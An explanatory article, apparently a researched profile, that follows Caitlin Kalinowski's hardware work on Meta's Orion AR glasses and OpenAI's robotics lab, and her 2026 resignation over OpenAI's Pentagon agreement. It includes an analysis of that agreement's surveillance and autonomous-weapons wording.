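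Kalinowski therefore inherited the lens material, a facility for making the waveguides, a large chip team and the wristband technology, along with a product that Meta was about to cancel. According to *Explaining Orion* (Rijo, 2026), Meta originally planned to sell the glasses by 2024 but shelved that plan in 2022 because they cost too much to make. Orion became a device for demonstrations and internal development.

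In her 2023 interview with Meta, Kalinowski said the AR glasses depended on about six new technologies, each at least as difficult as the lenses that had been the hardest part of the Quest Pro. She could ship VR headsets regularly because they mostly used existing parts or modified phone parts. All six new technologies had to work before anyone could consider shipping the glasses.

Yu drew the same lesson from Orion, and advised engineers to use as few new technologies as they can because each one lowers the chance of success. If six inventions each have an independent two-in-three chance of working, the chance that they all work is about 9%. Meta said it had given Orion a less than 10% chance of success.

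She also had to get used to the uncertainty. Many of her engineers had worked on the HoloLens AR headset at Microsoft, and slipping schedules didn't worry them. She said she was less comfortable than they were, and they would tell her that delays were "part of the deal". She wanted people to report mistakes early and tried to make that safe, or even fun.

### What her team did

 

In 2023 Meta described Kalinowski as "helping to lead" its work on AR hardware. Robert Shearer directed the work on the main chips, Barry Silverstein ran the optics research, and Yu led the software. Bosworth had been in charge of the whole division since 2017. Business Insider's *OpenAI hires Meta's former AR glasses lead to head its robotics team* (2024) credited Kalinowski with overseeing Orion's creation, which is generous because she arrived about eight years into the research.

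Meta's March 2025 engineering posts name more than a dozen people who worked on Orion, but not Kalinowski, possibly because she had already moved to OpenAI. Little is public about which design decisions were hers.

The best evidence for her contribution is that the glasses went from a set of unsolved problems in early 2023 to a working device in spring 2024, while she ran the hardware team. In a September 2024 interview, Bosworth said he had first tried the displays about a year before, and had tried them with working software four or five months before.

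The glasses still weren't finished. In April 2024 the puck ran so hot that staff put cold cans of soda on it during demonstrations. Yu's engineers spent several months making the software more efficient, so that work probably continued until about the time Kalinowski left.

In an interview that spring for Sutrich's *Meta's upcoming glasses are the OMG moment that AR needs*, she compared trying the glasses to first trying the original Rift, and said "nothing prepares you" for the wide view. She was promoting her own product, but Stratechery's interviewer was just as enthusiastic a few months later, and found that the low resolution hardly mattered when the real world was clearly visible.

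She also told Sutrich that Meta had changed its plans for the glasses to take advantage of AI. For example, software that cleans up noisy images allows smaller cameras, which leaves more room for batteries and processors. Her team was studying how people reacted to the Ray-Ban Meta, the company's camera glasses without a display, including how a visible recording light made them more comfortable around the glasses.

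### Why Orion stayed a prototype

Meta said at the launch that Orion was representative of a product it could sell, but that it preferred to keep developing the glasses internally. Cost was the main obstacle. Bosworth had said in December 2023 that the company built them on a "prohibitively expensive technology path".

Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of the $10,000 cost, but most accounts attribute it to the lenses. Road to VR's *Meta Details Path to ‘Significantly Reduced Costs’ of Next-gen AR’s Most Critical Component* called them the most expensive part. They are made of silicon carbide, which is so hard that cutting and polishing it takes diamond tools. The ridges of the grating also have to slope, and few factories had equipment that could cut sloped ridges, so Meta set up its own facility and had tools custom-made.

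Manufacturers cut the lenses from discs of material called wafers, and the size of the wafers matters too. If each lens needs a circle 45 mm across, a four-inch wafer has room for three lenses and an eight-inch wafer has room for 14. Suppliers have been moving from four-inch wafers to eight-inch ones. They had also expanded production for an electric car boom that turned out smaller than they had hoped, and Calafiore said the resulting surplus was bringing the price down.

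The microLEDs were the other expensive part. UploadVR's *Meta's Head Of AR Glasses Hardware Claims They're As Mindblowing...* cited reporting by Wayne Ma of The Information that too few of them worked after production. The supply chain added to the difficulty. Suppliers made the microLEDs in one place, mounted them on a wafer in another, sent them to the US for bonding to a second wafer, and shipped them overseas again for assembly.

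Ma also reported that the US restricts exports of silicon carbide because the military uses it in radar. Meta would therefore have to assemble the glasses in the US, although most of the parts came from China and Taiwan.

Meta could afford the price for a test device. It planned to build about 1,000 pairs, which would cost $10 million, and it had already spent tens of billions of dollars on AR and VR. But Bosworth wanted the consumer version to cost about as much as a phone or laptop, and Road to VR reported a target of around $1,500.

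### What Meta has done since

The first product to use Orion's technology was the Meta Ray-Ban Display, which went on sale in September 2025 for $799. It comes with the Neural Band, a consumer version of Orion's wristband. Its display is much more limited than Orion's, with a view of about 20° in one eye, which is enough for messages and directions but not for a virtual television on the wall.

A closer successor, code-named Artemis, is reportedly due in 2027. According to Ma's 2023 reporting, Meta planned to save money on it with an older type of projector, glass waveguides and a field of view of about 50°. Bosworth confirmed in 2024 that the next prototypes were lighter, thinner and "dramatically cheaper", and that field of view was one of the trade-offs. He expected a consumer launch in three to five years, between 2027 and 2029.

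The future of the custom chips is less clear. Fortune (2024) reported a month before the launch that Meta had given up designing its own chips for future glasses and would buy them from companies such as Qualcomm. Meta denied this in its launch post, but has since acknowledged that its Ray-Ban Meta glasses and Quest headsets both use other companies' chips.

In September 2026 Meta announced another device that weighs almost exactly as much as Orion. Herrera (2026) reported in *Meta announces new lightweight virtual reality glasses to one-up Apple's Vision Pro* that the Meta VR Glasses weigh 100 g, cost $1,299 and will ship in spring 2027. They are for VR and lack Orion's see-through lenses, but like Orion they move the computer off the face and into a separate puck. The puck connects by cable, as Pero (2026) found in *Meta VR Glasses Hands-On*. Bosworth had earlier argued that a wireless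 puck made little sense for a VR headset because it would save little weight and add a lot of cost.

Meta also updated the Display glasses at the same event, but Herrera mentions no successor to Orion. Snap had started taking orders that month for AR glasses with a claimed 51° field of view, about the same as Ma had reported for Artemis.

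## What was OpenAI's robotics program, and which part of it did she run?

OpenAI has had two robotics programs. The first taught a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube and closed in October 2020, mainly for lack of training data. The second developed in 2024 and 2025. By January 2026, it had about 100 people using robot arms to do household chores and recording the work to train an AI model.

Kalinowski joined in November 2024, four months after leaving Meta, and ran hardware and operations for the second program. She probably never ran its AI research, although her first announcement suggested she would lead the whole program.

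### The hand that solved a Rubik's Cube

OpenAI began working on robotics in its early years. VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team* traced the work from Roboschool, a free robot simulator released in May 2017, to a robot that could learn a task after seeing it done once. The best-known result came in October 2019, when *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) presented a five-fingered hand that could work the puzzle by itself. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, led the team. Peter Welinder, a co-author of the paper, headed the company's Consumer Hardware Division by March 2026.

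An ordinary solving program chose which faces to turn, and the AI model had the harder job of turning them with the fingers of one hand without dropping the cube. The model learned by reinforcement learning, which means trying movements, getting a score and doing more of whatever scored well. The team trained it entirely in simulation because a real hand would wear out long before the model had practised enough. In simulation, it built up the equivalent of 13,000 years of experience.

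Simulation never quite matches the real world. If real rubber grips a little more than the simulated rubber, or a joint is slightly loose, a model that worked perfectly in simulation can drop the cube. Akkaya and colleagues addressed this with a method they called automatic domain randomization. Training starts in a single simulated world. Once the model does well there, the software begins to vary properties such as the cube's size and the fingertips' friction, and it widens each range whenever the model performs well at the range's limits.

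If the simulated cube starts at 57 mm wide, the software might first vary its width between 56 and 58 mm, and later between 54 and 60. By the end of training, the model had handled so many odd cubes and hands that the real ones were just another variation. It also had a memory, which let it adjust to how slippery the cube was during an attempt.

The best version solved about 20% of the hardest scrambles and 60% of easier ones. It kept working when researchers tied some of its fingers together or put a leather glove on it.

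### Why OpenAI closed the first team

The closure became public in July 2021, when Zaremba mentioned almost in passing on a Weights & Biases podcast, *What could make AI conscious?*, that he had disbanded the team. Oitzman (2024), in *OpenAI is restarting its robotics research group*, dates the closure itself to that month, but OpenAI told VentureBeat that it had made the decision in October 2020.

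Zaremba's main reason was a lack of data. OpenAI's language models had improved enormously through pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of existing text before it is trained for a specific task. He estimated that pre-training made "IQ points" 100 times cheaper. No comparable record of human hand movements existed, so the robotics team had to generate its own data, and he no longer thought that would be enough.

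He still believed in the team's approach, and said OpenAI would probably have continued if it had been a robotics company. But its aim was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, and he thought there were quicker ways to reach it. OpenAI officially gave a similar explanation, saying that other methods, such as training models on people's ratings of their answers, were producing faster progress.

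Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later gave a more practical account. In *OpenAI wants to implant its ChatGPT-style tech into humanoid robots*, O'Brien (2024) quoted him as saying that the company had started on robots too early and was "dealing with bad simulators and breaking tendons" (the cords that pulled the fingers). Language models have no mechanical parts to break, and the company could do more with the same researchers elsewhere.

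Other roboticists disagreed about whether relying on simulation had been a mistake. VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* (2021) described one camp that expected simulated practice to be enough even for jobs like assembling electronics, and another that wanted data from the real world. OpenAI's result supports both to some extent. The hand worked on a real cube after training only in simulation, but 13,000 years of simulated practice had taught it only one task, and it still failed most of the time on the hardest scrambles.

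Zaremba also told the podcast that the field might revive if somebody found a natural way to collect a lot of robot data, or if a powerful video model could learn how the physical world behaves from footage, as language models had learned from text. He cautioned that video needs far more computing than text, and that such a large model might run too slowly to control a robot as it moves. OpenAI tried both approaches when it returned to robotics.

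### How OpenAI came back

At first OpenAI supplied AI to other companies' robots. On 29 February 2024 the robotics start-up Figure announced that OpenAI would build specialised models for its humanoids. Figure also raised $675 million from investors that included OpenAI's start-up fund. Welinder, then vice president of product and partnerships at OpenAI, gave OpenAI's statement about the deal. OpenAI had also backed 1X, another maker of humanoids.

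In May 2024 OpenAI restarted its own robotics research. Oitzman reported that the company was advertising for an engineer to train models for "our partners' robots", so it still expected others to build the hardware.

Kalinowski announced her move to OpenAI on 4 November, and Newsio's *OpenAI hires Meta’s former Orion head to lead its robotics efforts* gave her first day as 5 November. It also emerged on 4 November that OpenAI was an investor in Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco start-up that develops AI models for robots and had just raised $400 million.

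Two months later she started hiring people to build OpenAI's own robots. On 10 January 2025 she posted what she called the company's first robotics hardware jobs, which VentureBeat's *OpenAI has begun building out its robotics team* (2025) described:

- An electrical engineer would design the robots' sensors.
- A mechanical engineer would design gears, motors and linkages.
- A technical program manager would handle the logistics of a "data-gathering lab" and make sure its contract workers had what they needed.

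Kalinowski's post, which ForkLog reproduced, described the two engineering jobs as "very senior". McKay, in *OpenAI Posts New Hardware Robotics Jobs*, noted that OpenAI wanted people with experience designing for production in the millions, and took this as a hint of how many robots it hoped to make. The requirement may only reflect Kalinowski's background, since she had spent her career on products that sold in such numbers and would naturally look for people who had done the same.

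OpenAI restarted its robotics research in May 2024, with other companies' robots in mind. It began working in earnest on its own hardware in January 2025, when, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI takes another shot at building robots*, it set out to build a new team from scratch. Sources therefore date the new team to either 2024 or January 2025, depending on which effort they are describing. Kalinowski arrived between the two, so she didn't start OpenAI's return to robotics, but she was there when its hardware work began in earnest.

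OpenAI also applied in January 2025 for a trademark covering "user-programmable humanoid robots". Figure ended the partnership in February. *OpenAI Appears to Be Entering Its Robotics Era* (Urwin, 2025) attributed this to what Figure considered a major breakthrough of its own. OpenAI's hardware plans probably strained the partnership, since they might have made the two companies competitors, as VentureBeat had pointed out a few weeks earlier. But there is no public evidence that the plans caused the split.

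### The lab in San Francisco

OpenAI opened its data-gathering lab that same month and said nothing about it. Business Insider's *Inside OpenAI's renewed push into robotics* gave the first detailed account in January 2026, relying on unnamed insiders. The lab shared a San Francisco building with the company's finance team. About 100 data collectors worked there, teaching a robotic arm to do household tasks as a step towards a humanoid robot. The lab had more than quadrupled in less than a year, and OpenAI planned a second one across the bay in Richmond, California.

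Gizmochina added that the lab ran 24 hours a day and had at least a dozen robotics engineers. If it also ran seven days a week and each person worked 40 hours a week, about 24 of the 100 people would have been on shift at any moment. The operation was substantial but small for a company of OpenAI's size.

All of OpenAI's hardware projects, including robotics, were at an early stage and none formed part of its "core mission", according to a person familiar with the company's strategy quoted in TMTPost's *OpenAI Builds Humanoid Robotics Lab, Expands More Than Fourfold Since Launch* (2026). But a week before the report, OpenAI had invited companies that manufacture in the US to submit proposals to supply its robotics, consumer device and data centre projects.

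Running such a lab is more like running a small factory than doing research. Robot arms break, shifts need filling, and someone has to notice when a camera has moved. OpenAI later advertised for an *Operations Manager, Data Acquisition* to take charge of the whole system, which the listing described as robot stations, "a large managed workforce" and facilities. This work was probably a large part of what the company meant by "operational topics" in its statement about Kalinowski.

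### How teleoperation becomes a trained policy

A conventional industrial robot follows instructions that an engineer has written for each task. This works well if every part arrives in the same place, as on an assembly line, but nobody can write instructions for every possible heap of laundry. A model can instead learn the movements from examples, and teleoperation is one way to collect them.

Roboticists call the trained result a policy, meaning a rule that takes in what the robot senses and gives out its next movement. The usual steps are these:

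1. A person moves a hand-held controller, and the robot arm copies the motion.
2. A computer records the camera images, the position of each joint and the operator's commands many times a second, along with a description such as "put the mug in the dishwasher".
3. Staff or software throw out recordings in which the operator fumbled.
4. Engineers give a model the images and the description, and have it predict what the operator did next. They adjust the model to make its predictions closer.
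5. They run the model on the arm with nobody at the controls, see where it fails, and collect more examples of those situations.

In its simplest form, the fourth step reduces a single number:

error = average of (operator's movement − predicted movement)²

To use invented figures, a 30-second recording sampled 50 times a second provides 1,500 examples to average over. The model only has to learn how people tend to move their hand when they see a particular picture with a particular instruction, not what a mug is for.

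A vision-language-action model (VLA) usually begins as a model that has already learned from pictures and text on the internet, because starting with no knowledge would take an impossible number of recordings. It can therefore recognise a mug before it has moved an arm. Zaremba's team had lacked this pre-training.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the design of its robot models, but a Stanford system called OpenVLA works this way. Moo Jin Kim, the graduate student who developed it, told OPB (*ChatGPT can help write an essay*, 2025) that it was a step towards a ChatGPT for robotics, but that a lot of work remained. OpenVLA describes each movement with seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation, and one for how far it opens. It divides the range of each number into 256 steps, then picks a step much as a chatbot picks its next word. If the gripper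 could move up to 5 cm in either direction at a time, each step would be about 0.4 mm.

Skilled operators rarely get into trouble, so a model trained to copy them has hundreds of examples of mugs being picked up properly and hardly any of mugs sliding out of the gripper. When it makes a small mistake, it faces a situation its examples didn't cover, where it is more likely to make another. Suppose the arm has a 1% chance each second of making a mistake it can't recover from. It will finish a one-minute chore about 55% of the time, but a five-minute chore only about 5% of the time. Engineers therefore also need recordings of people recovering from mistakes.

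Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence argued in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* that a robot model must be trained on a wide range of tasks and conditions before it can handle new ones, and that simulated data alone couldn't prepare it for the physical world. OpenAI, an investor in their company, evidently took a similar view, since it was hiring data collectors. But it hadn't given up on simulation, as Urwin found it advertising in September 2025 for an engineer to build virtual training environments.

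People produce data slowly, however. If 100 collectors each work 2,000 hours a year and half of that time gives usable recordings, the lab gets 100,000 hours a year, or about 11 years of experience. At that rate, it would take more than a thousand years to match the 13,000 years of simulated experience used to train the Rubik's Cube model. An hour of a person doing the job correctly is far more useful than an hour of random fumbling, and data from a real arm contains no simulator errors. But a gap this large helps explain why OpenAI also wanted another source of experience.

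### What the video models were meant to add

That other source was video. Sora, OpenAI's video generator, learned from a vast amount of footage to make short films from written descriptions. When OpenAI first showed Sora in February 2024, the company called such models a route to "world simulators", because a model must have learned something about how balls behave to generate a convincing film of one rolling off a table.

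Aditya Ramesh led this research, and OpenAI named him as head of its Robotics Division in March 2026. According to Tokenfeed's *OpenAI wants to put a robot in every home*, OpenAI had rebuilt the robotics team under his world simulation program since January 2025. Tokenfeed is an obscure site, but OpenAI's description of his position makes the account plausible.

Such a model could help a robot in two main ways. First, engineers could use it as the starting point for a policy, as they now use language models. The policy would then already encode the fact that an unsupported mug falls, and it might need fewer teleoperated examples. Zaremba had this in mind when he said that a model with a strong understanding of video would be much easier to train for handling objects.

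Engineers could also use the model to let robots practice in simulation. They would give it a picture of a kitchen and a proposed arm movement, and it would generate what happens next. A robot could try a thousand ways of lifting a pan without damaging anything. The Rubik's Cube project also trained in simulation, but programmers wrote that simulator's physics, while this model learned its physics from footage. The approach is appealing because Altman had complained about bad simulators.

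But video leaves out much of what a robot needs. A film of someone squeezing a sponge doesn't record how hard they squeezed or which muscles they used. Teleoperation records the commands sent to the arm, and with suitable sensors it can record forces too. Teleoperation data therefore complements the breadth of video by connecting it to an actual machine.

Kalinowski was sceptical of the video models available in May 2026. Her complaint that AI design tools didn't understand friction or contact also applied to these models. Her example was folding a piece of paper four times, making a hole in it, and asking where the hole will be when the paper is unfolded. A robot handling wet dishes has the same problem with friction.

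### What she announced and what OpenAI said later

Kalinowski wrote in November 2024 that she was joining OpenAI "to lead robotics and consumer hardware" and would "initially focus on OpenAI's robotics work and partnerships". On 9 March 2026, two days after she announced her resignation, OpenAI issued a correction to the press coverage, stating that she "was not the head of all robotics at OpenAI". The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026) printed the correction in full.

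| Area | Her announcement in 2024 | OpenAI's statement in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot hardware | She would lead it | She was responsible for it |
| Robotics operations | Not mentioned, apart from partnerships | She was responsible for "operational topics" |
| Robotics research and engineering | Implied by "lead robotics" | She was not a researcher and did not lead Robotics Engineering |
| The robotics group as a whole | She would lead it | Aditya Ramesh led it |
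| Consumer devices | She would lead them | Peter Welinder headed them |

Kalinowski and OpenAI both had reasons to describe her job in a way that suited them. New recruits usually present their jobs in the best light, and Kalinowski wrote her announcement the day before she started, so it described a plan. OpenAI was dealing with headlines that its head of robotics had quit over a military contract. It doesn't seem to have publicly objected to "lead robotics" during the previous 16 months.

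OpenAI's statement is still fairly believable, because OpenAI names the people who held the other jobs and many employees could have contradicted it. OpenAI also concedes a lot, since hardware and operations are a large part of a robotics program. Its denial that she was a researcher is irrelevant, because she never claimed to be one.

The denial that Kalinowski led "Robotics Engineering" is harder to interpret. She had advertised for electrical and mechanical engineers, and designing a robot's sensors and gears is engineering. The capital letters suggest the name of a particular team, perhaps the one that wrote the robots' control software. If so, she could have led the hardware engineers without leading Robotics Engineering.

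Reporters never agreed on her title. Mobile World Live called her a member of a team when she joined. In January 2025 VentureBeat called her a member of technical staff, McKay called her hardware director, and ForkLog called her head of robotics and consumer devices, all based on the same hiring post. Engadget's *OpenAI's robotics hardware lead resigns following deal with the Department of Defense* (2026) initially used "head of robotics" but changed it to "robotics hardware lead" on the morning of 8 March, the day before OpenAI's statement. The revised title is probably the most accurate short description anyone has given.

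### What the record of her work shows

OpenAI's statement about her robotics job fits the public record better than the 2024 announcement does, but the record also shows that it understates her importance.

Hiring is the best-documented part of her work. Michigan Public, which carried NPR's report on her resignation, said her role focused on building out the robotics organisation as it grew. According to her LinkedIn profile, this included recruiting for the company's expansion into physical infrastructure and machinery. She told Lenny's Newsletter that she had been able to attract some of the best people in the field and "help build a robotics program there", a more modest description than "lead".

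She said she couldn't hire people who had already built the kind of robot she was interested in by the million, because nobody had. Instead, she looked for self-driving car engineers, who already knew about sensors and safety trade-offs, along with roboticists who could design a machine from scratch and people who had scaled up other products. She also wanted engineers in their twenties who used AI for everything, and found that they worked much faster.

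She was probably responsible for the data lab's equipment and for keeping it running, while Ramesh's researchers decided what data they wanted and trained models on it. One of her first three job advertisements was for the person who would organise the lab, and OpenAI later confirmed that she handled operations. None of this evidence shows that she managed the lab, or who she hired and how many people there were.

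Less is known about her supply chain work. In the interview, she explained that a robot's motors depend on magnets, which have to be mined, processed and built into actuators before they can go into an arm. She said that without the right magnets, engineers would have to design new actuators that might be larger and less efficient. Her earlier products had few such motors, so she presumably learned much of this at OpenAI. She wouldn't discuss anything she had worked on there, and there is no evidence that she took part in the January 2026 search for American manufacturers.

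Kalinowski was new to robotics when she joined OpenAI. She credited Leila Takayama, who researches how people react to robots, with teaching her that a robot should look in a direction before turning that way, so that it doesn't startle anyone. This is useful to know when designing a robot's body. But because she was new to the field, OpenAI probably had not put her in charge of its robot-learning research.

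She regularly discussed production volumes with Altman, the chief executive. She recalled that whenever they talked about something important, he asked why the plan wasn't 100 or 10,000 times bigger, and she came to think she had been too cautious in some areas. Her title was "member of technical staff", but these discussions show that she was obviously not a junior engineer.

Her views also differed somewhat from the lab's reported goal, since Business Insider's sources described the household arms as part of an effort to build a humanoid. She doubted that one humanoid shape could do every job, and expected most robots to look different from one another. She said a factory that needs ten screws in every laptop case should use a machine built for that. OpenAI's job advertisements mentioned "a broad range of robotic form factors", which fits her view. She may have persuaded the lab or been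 overruled, or the question may not have needed settling while the lab was still working with arms.

### Did the job change after she arrived?

In its statement, OpenAI described its organisation as of March 2026 and didn't say whether it had always been structured that way. Her job may well have shrunk in 2025, when OpenAI bought io, the hardware start-up associated with the designer Jony Ive. That could explain why someone else was in charge of consumer hardware when she left, though she had joined to lead it.

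The timing is consistent with this, but there is little evidence for it. Her speaker listing for HumanX in March 2025, two months before the purchase, gave her title as "Member of Technical Staff, Product and Hardware". This sounds broader than robotics and might mean she still had some responsibility for consumer products. But her biography on the same page still described her as a current employee of Facebook, so the page is not a reliable source. No public account connects her with a particular OpenAI consumer device, before or after the purchase.

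Ive was already working with OpenAI on an AI device when Kalinowski was hired, as Newsio mentioned in its report on her hiring, so she would have had to share consumer hardware with him from the beginning. Digital Trends took her announcement to mean that she would work on robotics, and not necessarily on AI gadgets. She had written that she would focus on robotics "initially", so she may have expected to move to consumer devices later, and the io purchase may have prevented that.

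The robotics half of her job had nothing to do with io. If Tokenfeed is right, OpenAI was rebuilding the robotics team under Ramesh's research program by January 2025, two months after she arrived and four months before the io purchase. Her authority over robotics was therefore probably limited to hardware and operations almost from the start.

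## Why did she resign from OpenAI, and where did she go?

Kalinowski resigned because she thought OpenAI had rushed its agreement with the Pentagon. She named two dangers, surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and weapons that kill without human authorization, but said her main complaint was about how the company had made the decision. By then OpenAI had tightened the wording on surveillance but hadn't changed the wording on weapons. In August 2026 she joined Anthropic, whose talks with the Pentagon had collapsed just before OpenAI made its deal.

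### From Anthropic's talks to her resignation

Anthropic was already supplying AI to the Pentagon when the dispute began, under a contract that restricted how the military could use its models. The blogger thezvi wrote in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that Anthropic was happy to continue on those terms. The Pentagon wanted a new contract allowing "all lawful use".

Anthropic refused to allow its AI to be used for mass surveillance inside the US or for fully autonomous weapons, which attack targets without a person's approval. Michigan Public reported that Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, said the department needed the flexibility to use commercial AI in any lawful operation. According to thezvi, Anthropic was willing to end the contract and help the military wind it down. The government instead moved to blacklist the company as a "supply chain risk", a label that can shut a supplier out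 of defense work.

OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February 2026, right after the move against Anthropic. Altman said it contained the same two limits, and wrote in a post quoted by techyes that the department "reflects them in law and policy". The next day OpenAI published part of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. The company said it wanted to calm relations between the government and the AI labs. It had asked the department to offer every lab the same terms, and it opposed calling Anthropic a supply chain risk.

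Some customers were angry. Levy (2026), reporting for the San Francisco radio station KALW, wrote that uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% the day after the announcement. We can't tell from the percentage alone how many people left, and a week later ChatGPT and Claude were still the top two free apps in Apple's US store.

On 2 March OpenAI announced two additional clauses on surveillance in its Pentagon deal. The amended wording was in force when Kalinowski announced her resignation on X and LinkedIn on Saturday 7 March. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s robotics chief quits over the Pentagon deal* (2026) placed the blacklisting, the deal and the resignation in a single week, but she announced her resignation eight days after the deal.

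### Process or terms?

Kalinowski didn't object to military work as such. She wrote that AI "has an important role in national security", but that the two uses she named were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". In a later post, quoted in ARY News' *OpenAI Robotics head resigns after deal with Pentagon*, she said OpenAI had announced the deal "without the guardrails defined" and called this "a governance concern first and foremost". Governance here presumably means who gets to approve such a deal and what they have to settle before the company commits to it.

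Taken literally, this is an objection to process, but she probably had doubts about the contract's terms as well. "First and foremost" leaves room for a second objection, and she wouldn't have needed to mention judges or human authorization if she cared only about procedure. Her posts don't identify a clause she would have changed.

The amendment of 2 March weakens her complaint, because OpenAI had defined its limits on surveillance more clearly by the time she quit. But it also suggests that she was right about the announcement, since OpenAI added surveillance clauses three days after making the deal and so probably hadn't thought the issue through beforehand.

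OpenAI, by contrast, wrote that it had previously stayed out of classified work because its safeguards weren't ready, and that it had been working hard on them since. Both accounts could be true if the engineers spent months on the safeguards and the negotiators only days on the contract. Kalinowski's complaint is hard to check from outside because her posts didn't say who inside OpenAI had reviewed the deal or how long they had been given.

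Her objection resembles her first rule for products, which is to agree on the must-haves before design starts, though that may be a coincidence. She was also careful not to blame individuals, saying the decision was "about principle, not people" (Oreskovic, 2026, *A high profile OpenAI departure points straight at the Pentagon deal*).

The published agreement covers AI models running in the cloud and doesn't mention robots. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon wanted anything her team was building.

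### Do the red lines hold?

An OpenAI spokesperson responded to the resignation by restating the company's red lines, telling NPR that the agreement made them clear: "no domestic surveillance and no autonomous weapons". The statement addressed a complaint about the agreement's terms but not the complaint Kalinowski had put first, that it was rushed.

OpenAI lists three red lines. The wording it has published from the contract is narrower in places.

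| Subject | OpenAI's red line | Contract wording in February | Change on 2 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information | No intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, including with purchased personal data |
| Weapons | No directing of autonomous weapons | No independent directing of them where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | None |
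| Other decisions | No high-stakes automated decisions | No taking over of decisions for which the same rules require a person's approval | None |

These limits qualify a general permission to use the system "for all lawful purposes". The Decoder called this softer than what Anthropic had demanded and open to interpretation.

The weapons clause has the largest gap. OpenAI's red line is absolute, while the clause applies only where another rule already requires human control. The main one is Pentagon directive 3000.09, which the contract cites. It requires designers to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before the military develops or fields them. It doesn't ban such weapons or require a person to approve every strike. If officials approved a weapon that attacks by itself, the published clause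 might not stop an OpenAI model from directing it. That would be lethal autonomy without human authorization, at least at the moment of attack.

OpenAI relies more on engineering than on this clause. Its models run only in the cloud, and it argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself. This argument is convincing for a drone that has to keep working after an enemy jams its radio, but less so for a system in which a model in a data centre picks targets and sends the coordinates over a working connection. To detect such a use, OpenAI would depend on its security-cleared staff and its classifiers, programs that flag forbidden uses.

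The February wording on surveillance was weak. A monitoring programme with any constraints is arguably not "unconstrained", and information that a company sells openly may not count as private. US agencies have bought and used such information. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, told Senator Ron Wyden that its analysts had made five warrantless searches of purchased location data from Americans' phones in two and a half years.

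AI makes purchased data more dangerous because it removes the labour that used to limit the data's use. If an analyst needs an hour to combine one person's location records, address and social media posts into a profile, a million profiles would take about 500 working years. Many copies of a model could build them in days, and every step might be legal.

The March amendment prohibits deliberate tracking of US persons (mainly citizens and permanent residents), including through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The agreement supplies a model, not phone data, and the federal government's usual definition of personally identifiable information includes anything that someone could link to a particular person. Levy therefore went too far in objecting that phone data doesn't count as such information and that the contract thus gives the Pentagon sweeping access to it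 in real time. But the published clause doesn't define its terms, and data brokers often claim that records tied to a phone's advertising number are anonymous.

The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" may matter more. American agencies that spy on foreigners also collect messages Americans send to those foreigners, and officials and civil liberties groups have argued for years about whether searching those messages for an American's name is domestic surveillance. OpenAI said the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, wouldn't use the service without a new agreement. That assurance would remove much of the problem, but it isn't in the two clauses OpenAI quoted.

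Neither clause mentions judges or warrants. At face value, the amendment is stricter than Kalinowski's own position, since it forbids intentional domestic surveillance even with a court's approval. But it begins with the words "Consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer could argue that it bans only what was already illegal.

OpenAI says the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so relaxing those rules later wouldn't relax the contract. The published text supports this for directive 3000.09, which it cites by date, but it gives no date for "applicable law" or "Department policy", which determine when a weapon needs human control. Only excerpts of the contract are public, so an unpublished clause may settle the question.

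The companies disagreed over who decides which uses are acceptable. Anthropic wanted to rule out certain uses even if the government considered them lawful. OpenAI accepted the legal standard and kept control of the software, arguing that this protects its red lines better than a usage policy nobody can enforce. It has a point, because a company that can't see how a customer uses its model can't detect a violation. But if the Pentagon's lawyers declare a use lawful and OpenAI disagrees, the published wording doesn't establish whose view prevails. OpenAI can end the contract if the government breaks it, though that might put OpenAI in the position Anthropic was in that February.

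OpenAI's reply is fairly strong on surveillance after 2 March but weak on weapons. The only part of the contract that OpenAI visibly fixed before Kalinowski resigned covers surveillance, the first of her two lines.

### Protest and aftermath

Others shared Kalinowski's concerns. Levy reported that hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees had already signed an open letter asking their companies to keep limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The signers didn't necessarily oppose the deal, since OpenAI maintains that it kept those limits. Oreskovic reported more direct criticism from employees and observers who thought OpenAI had stepped in after Anthropic refused the terms, but mentioned no other resignation over the deal.

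Her departure doesn't seem to have changed the contract. The only published amendment came five days before her announcement, and in late July OpenAI's statement still listed 2 March as its latest update.

The agreement's approach may spread. The Decoder reported in March that the government wanted to make "all lawful use" the standard wording for every AI company it works with. OpenAI had asked for its terms to be available to other labs, which is different from making them compulsory. The Pentagon also planned a working group with the leading labs and cloud companies to discuss privacy and new AI capabilities.

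Human control of weapons came up again at a Senate hearing, where Senator Jacky Rosen asked Hegseth to guarantee that a person would be involved in any targeting decision made with AI. According to *Anthropic*, from the news digest techyes, Hegseth focused on Anthropic's refusal to accept the department's terms and called its chief executive, Dario Amodei, an "ideological lunatic".

### Her seat at Axon

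In her resignation post, Kalinowski said she was taking a little time off but remained "very focused on building responsible physical AI". She didn't explain what would make it responsible. In her May interview with Lenny's Newsletter, Kalinowski, who had spent years on headset tracking, discussed her reasons for leaving OpenAI and how technologies built for VR had become the foundation of modern warfare.

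She was still on Axon's board. Axon's *Schedule 14A* (2026) lists only nine nominees for nine seats at the annual meeting on 28 May, so shareholders almost certainly re-elected her. She is also a director of the Institute of Contemporary Art in San Francisco and advises many start-ups, according to VectorShift's *Board & Leadership*.

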